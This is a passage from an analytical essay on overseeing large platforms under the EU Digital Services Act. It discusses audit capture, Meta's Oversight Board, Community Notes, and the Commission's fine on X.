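Platforms' money supports all four, since the DSA makes the largest services pay the Commission a yearly supervision fee. Whether a dissatisfied platform can stop paying matters more. X can replace its auditor, but it cannot replace the Commission and could at most challenge the fee in court, as Meta and TikTok did. In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting their fees because the Commission had adopted its calculation method through the wrong legal procedure.

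### Auditors whom the platform hires

Solarova and colleagues describe the risk of audit capture, in which auditors produce biased results because they depend, financially or otherwise, on the platforms they examine. An auditor who wants to keep a client can do this without lying, by accepting the platform's own benchmark, reading a policy instead of testing the software, or describing a serious fault as a gap in the paperwork.

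Article 37 of the DSA sets conditions meant to prevent this:

- The firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the next 12.
- It may not audit the same platform under the Act for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.
- It must have proven expertise and objectivity.

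The first audit reports generally came with documents attesting that the auditors met these conditions, according to KPMG.

The rule on fees covers this year's fee but not the prospect of next year's contract. Suppose an audit earns a firm €1 million a year, the platform normally renews the contract nine times out of ten, and an honest but harsh first report halves the chance of the first renewal. If a firm can audit the platform for at most ten years, its expected income from later audits falls from about €5.5 million to €2.8 million after such a report. With a three-year limit, the firm would lose about €0.9 million.

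Shorter terms would therefore weaken but not remove the incentive to please the client, and each new auditor would have to learn a complicated system. Rotation also helps little if the platform picks the successor, as X did when it replaced its first auditor, FTI Consulting, which had been critical of it, with BDO. Albert adds that a British regulator had recently fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X. The DSA did not set up a comparable regulator to inspect its auditors' work.

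Of the nineteen services that had published two rounds of audits by late 2025, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. This low turnover could mean that services have captured their auditors, or just that they are satisfied with them. Some auditors do fail their clients. FTI, for example, found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years running. Pornhub kept FTI after the first finding but did not introduce age checks. According to Scott and Jahangir, it argued that the checks would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk.

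The audit of another pornography site, Stripchat, is more worrying. According to Compact, Stripchat was the only service to receive a fully positive opinion in the second round. About four months later, the Commission preliminarily found that Stripchat, Pornhub and two similar sites had not assessed the risks to minors thoroughly enough (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying*). The auditor may have looked at a different period or used a laxer standard, and Stripchat may still persuade the Commission that it complied. But if the finding stands, parents who relied on the audit would have been misled about the duty that concerned them most.

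Solarova and colleagues name rotation, publicly funded audit bodies and adversarial auditing as neglected alternatives. Public funding could work like the supervision fee, with platforms paying into a common fund and a public body assigning the auditors. An audit firm could then write a harsh report without losing the platform's business, although the firm might become reluctant to embarrass the public body that assigned the work. Adversarial auditing could mean paying a second team to look for faults the first missed. This would cost more, but the second team would have a reason to be thorough.

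### What the Oversight Board can order

Meta's payments to the Oversight Board go into an irrevocable trust, so the company can't take money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decide not to add more. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 it added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Social Media Today wrote that the renewal "wasn't a given". The new sum is less than half the earlier yearly minimum, so either the trust has money left over or the Board will have to manage with less.

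The Board's rulings on individual cases bind Meta. Its policy recommendations generally don't, but Meta must respond to them within 60 days. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that the Board made over 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025 and that Meta implemented about 75% of them. Some affected far more than one post. In *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) credits the Board with better notices to users whose posts Meta restricts because a government says they break local law. The notification rate for such restrictions is now close to 100%. Turner writes for Meta, but the improvement is worthwhile because a user who gets no notice can't appeal.

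In the 75% figure, a clearer notice and a fundamental change to a filter each count as one recommendation. Meta can also commit to rather little in its replies. The Board asked for a report every six months on the criteria Meta uses to choose countries for Community Notes, with evidence of how Meta applied them. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026) classed this as "implementing in part" and said the company intended to update the Board on "any criteria we consider".

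Meta's changes of January 2025 were a much harder test. The company ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, relaxed its rules on hateful speech and stopped scanning for "less severe policy violations". Its automated systems would look only for material such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Mark Zuckerberg complained of "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but Meta published no error rates to support the claim. The change probably meant fewer false blocks and more missed items, but outsiders had no good way to tell how many of each.

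In April 2025, the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily", with no public information on whether it had first examined their effect on human rights. Meta had not consulted the Board beforehand, as Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks* points out. The Board made 17 recommendations, and asked Meta to assess whether less automated detection would have uneven consequences in countries in crisis. In the same decisions, it ordered Meta to take down three posts that had encouraged violence during riots in Britain, but it had no power to order Meta to resume scanning for similar posts.

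This criticism is evidence that Meta's funding has not silenced the Board. A subtler worry is that the Board may have adapted to Meta's new policy. *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) sees signs that the Board became more permissive towards harmful or discriminatory speech. The Board says the January changes did not affect the outcomes of the cases it decided that April. One batch of decisions is too small to show a trend, especially since the Board chooses which cases to hear.

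The Board has had the least success in obtaining measurements. After Brazil's 2022 election, it called on Meta to develop a way to evaluate its work on elections and to share the figures. In October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still published counts of activity, such as the number of accounts removed, but no measure of how effective its enforcement was or where it failed. By then, Meta had wrongly acted against the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, and had applied its fraud rules too strictly to the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The Board could name these mistakes because the account holders were well known, but it could not say how many unknown candidates or activists had suffered similar ones.

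### Who controls Community Notes

X alone decides how to count the volunteers' votes on notes. Anyone can rerun X's public code to see how a change in the scoring affects each note, but they can't reverse the change.

X also decides who may take part. Since July 2025, it has let outside developers connect AI systems that write notes. These systems can't rate notes, so people still determine which ones appear. But admitting them can change which notes appear even if the scoring stays the same. Suppose raters give 20,000 ratings a day to 1,000 notes, an average of 20 each. If AI systems add 3,000 notes and the number of ratings stays the same, the average falls to five. A note needs at least five ratings before it can get a label, so many good notes by people would fall short.

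Meta has more control over its version, because outsiders know less about how it works. People need Meta's approval to write notes. In September 2025 the company said it had published only 6% of the more than 15,000 notes submitted, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*. The system is supposed to hold back notes that only one side likes, so a low share is not necessarily a fault. A better test is whether false posts get notes. The publication Indicator looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked, and found that only 3% had received a note (Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*).

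A published note also has little force. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* that Meta told the Board a note brings no strike against the post's author and does not reduce the post's distribution or income. She also describes a problem with using the system abroad. The software looks for whatever division best explains how people rate notes, which in some countries might be support for a football player. A note could then appear because rival fans agreed on it, even if they all had the same politics.

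In September 2026, Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela. The International Fact-Checking Network accused it of disregarding the Board's warnings about countries with severe polarisation or organised disinformation. The network has an interest in the dispute, because the notes may replace the work Meta pays fact-checkers to do. In Meta's defence, it isn't showing the test notes to users, and the Board wanted testing before any launch. But Meta will judge the results itself. It says it will move to a full launch, and away from fact-checkers, when it is confident that "the product is working well".

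### The Commission and the fine on X

A regulator can order changes that the Oversight Board can only recommend. Reporting illegal content on Facebook or Instagram used to take between 11 and 20 clicks. Meta has now promised the Commission a maximum of two, according to Punto Informatico's *DSA*, and may face a fine if it breaks that promise. The Commission secured the promise more than a year after its preliminary findings.

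People who accept that the Commission is powerful disagree about whether it is neutral. On 28 January 2026, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the decision to fine X €120 million, which they said they had obtained by subpoena. They called it "the EU's full secret censorship decision" and followed it with a 160-page report and a hearing. *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026), from ADF International, an advocacy group that supports X in the case, takes a similar view.

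Marsh and Seiling read the same document and found nothing of the kind. The committee's report claimed that the Commission wanted X's "coveted" internal data, but this part of the decision concerns data that any visitor to X can see. The Commission also has to publish a version of such decisions, so this one would not have stayed secret. The Commission sided with X on one point, how long researchers got access. Marsh and Seiling are researchers, who gain from wider access to data, but anyone can check their quotations against the published text.

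Their account of the decision's content is more convincing. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists X's breaches, such as its poor archive of advertisements, and X could correct all of them without removing any posts.

Regardless of this decision, critics of the Commission can still argue that the DSA requires platforms to reduce risks to elections and public debate, and that a company afraid of a large fine may remove lawful posts without any official asking it to. They may also suspect that the Commission chose X because of the politics of its owner, Elon Musk. The text of the decision can't disprove that, but the Commission's treatment of other companies offers some evidence. It did not fine TikTok over its advertising archive after TikTok made binding commitments, which could look like favouritism or a normal reward for cooperating. It did fine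 AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site uninvolved in the dispute over speech, €550 million. This makes it less likely that Musk's politics explain X's fine, although a few cases aren't enough to be sure.

X, related companies and Musk challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three cases, while The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU’s record €120 million fine* lists four. X alleges "prosecutorial bias", according to GB News' *Elon Musk's X takes EU to court over £105m censorship fine*. It also argues that the Commission's conditions for seeing the evidence made it hard to prepare a defence, according to Brandstätter and Hirst's (2026) *X challenges EU's evidence handling in Digital Services Act court appeal*. The cases were still pending when those arguments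 appeared in the EU's Official Journal in May 2026. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

### Adding overseers, or letting them check one another

Someone who distrusts the auditors can turn to the Commission, and then to the General Court if they distrust the Commission as well. But EU governments appoint the court's judges, and those governments also have views about American technology companies. Adding more overseers to the law doesn't solve this problem, because the last one will still have its own interests and nobody overseeing it.

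Another overseer can still be useful if it looks at the evidence for itself. If it only reads an earlier reviewer's report, or relies on the same records the operator selected, it will probably miss the same faults, much as filters with correlated errors do.

One overseer can also end up waiting for another, as BDO did when it withheld opinions on X because of the Commission's investigation. Albert warns that auditors could stay silent for years if they wait until every appeal has ended.

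Alternatively, several bodies can check the operator and one another, with none of them at the top. This is close to the divided power that Cohen and Suzor want. It works better if different people appoint and pay these bodies, and if each can get the evidence and start an inquiry without another's permission. Some of this already happens. The Commission reached its own view of Stripchat after an auditor had passed it, and the Berlin court ordered X to give researchers data without waiting for the Commission.

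The House committee published the X decision to discredit the Commission, but publication also let researchers compare the committee's claims with the text and learn how X had handled their requests.

Such a system is slow, and a platform can play one body off against another. It also needs records that all the bodies can examine. If only the operator has the blocked items, its critics and defenders can't settle how many blocks were wrong, so they tend to argue about each other's motives.

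An operator can still change its filter overnight, but the DSA requires a very large service to assess the risks before it introduces any function likely to have a "critical impact" on them. In 2024, TikTok withdrew from the EU market a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, after the Commission objected that it had launched the scheme without this assessment.

The platform first decides which changes are critical, and auditors have done little to challenge these decisions. Albert found that, in the first round of audits, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to make such an assessment, but did not say that any particular change should have been assessed. The Commission could limit platforms' discretion by listing some changes that always count as critical, such as a new threshold for removing political posts or an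 end to automated scanning for a whole category of violations.
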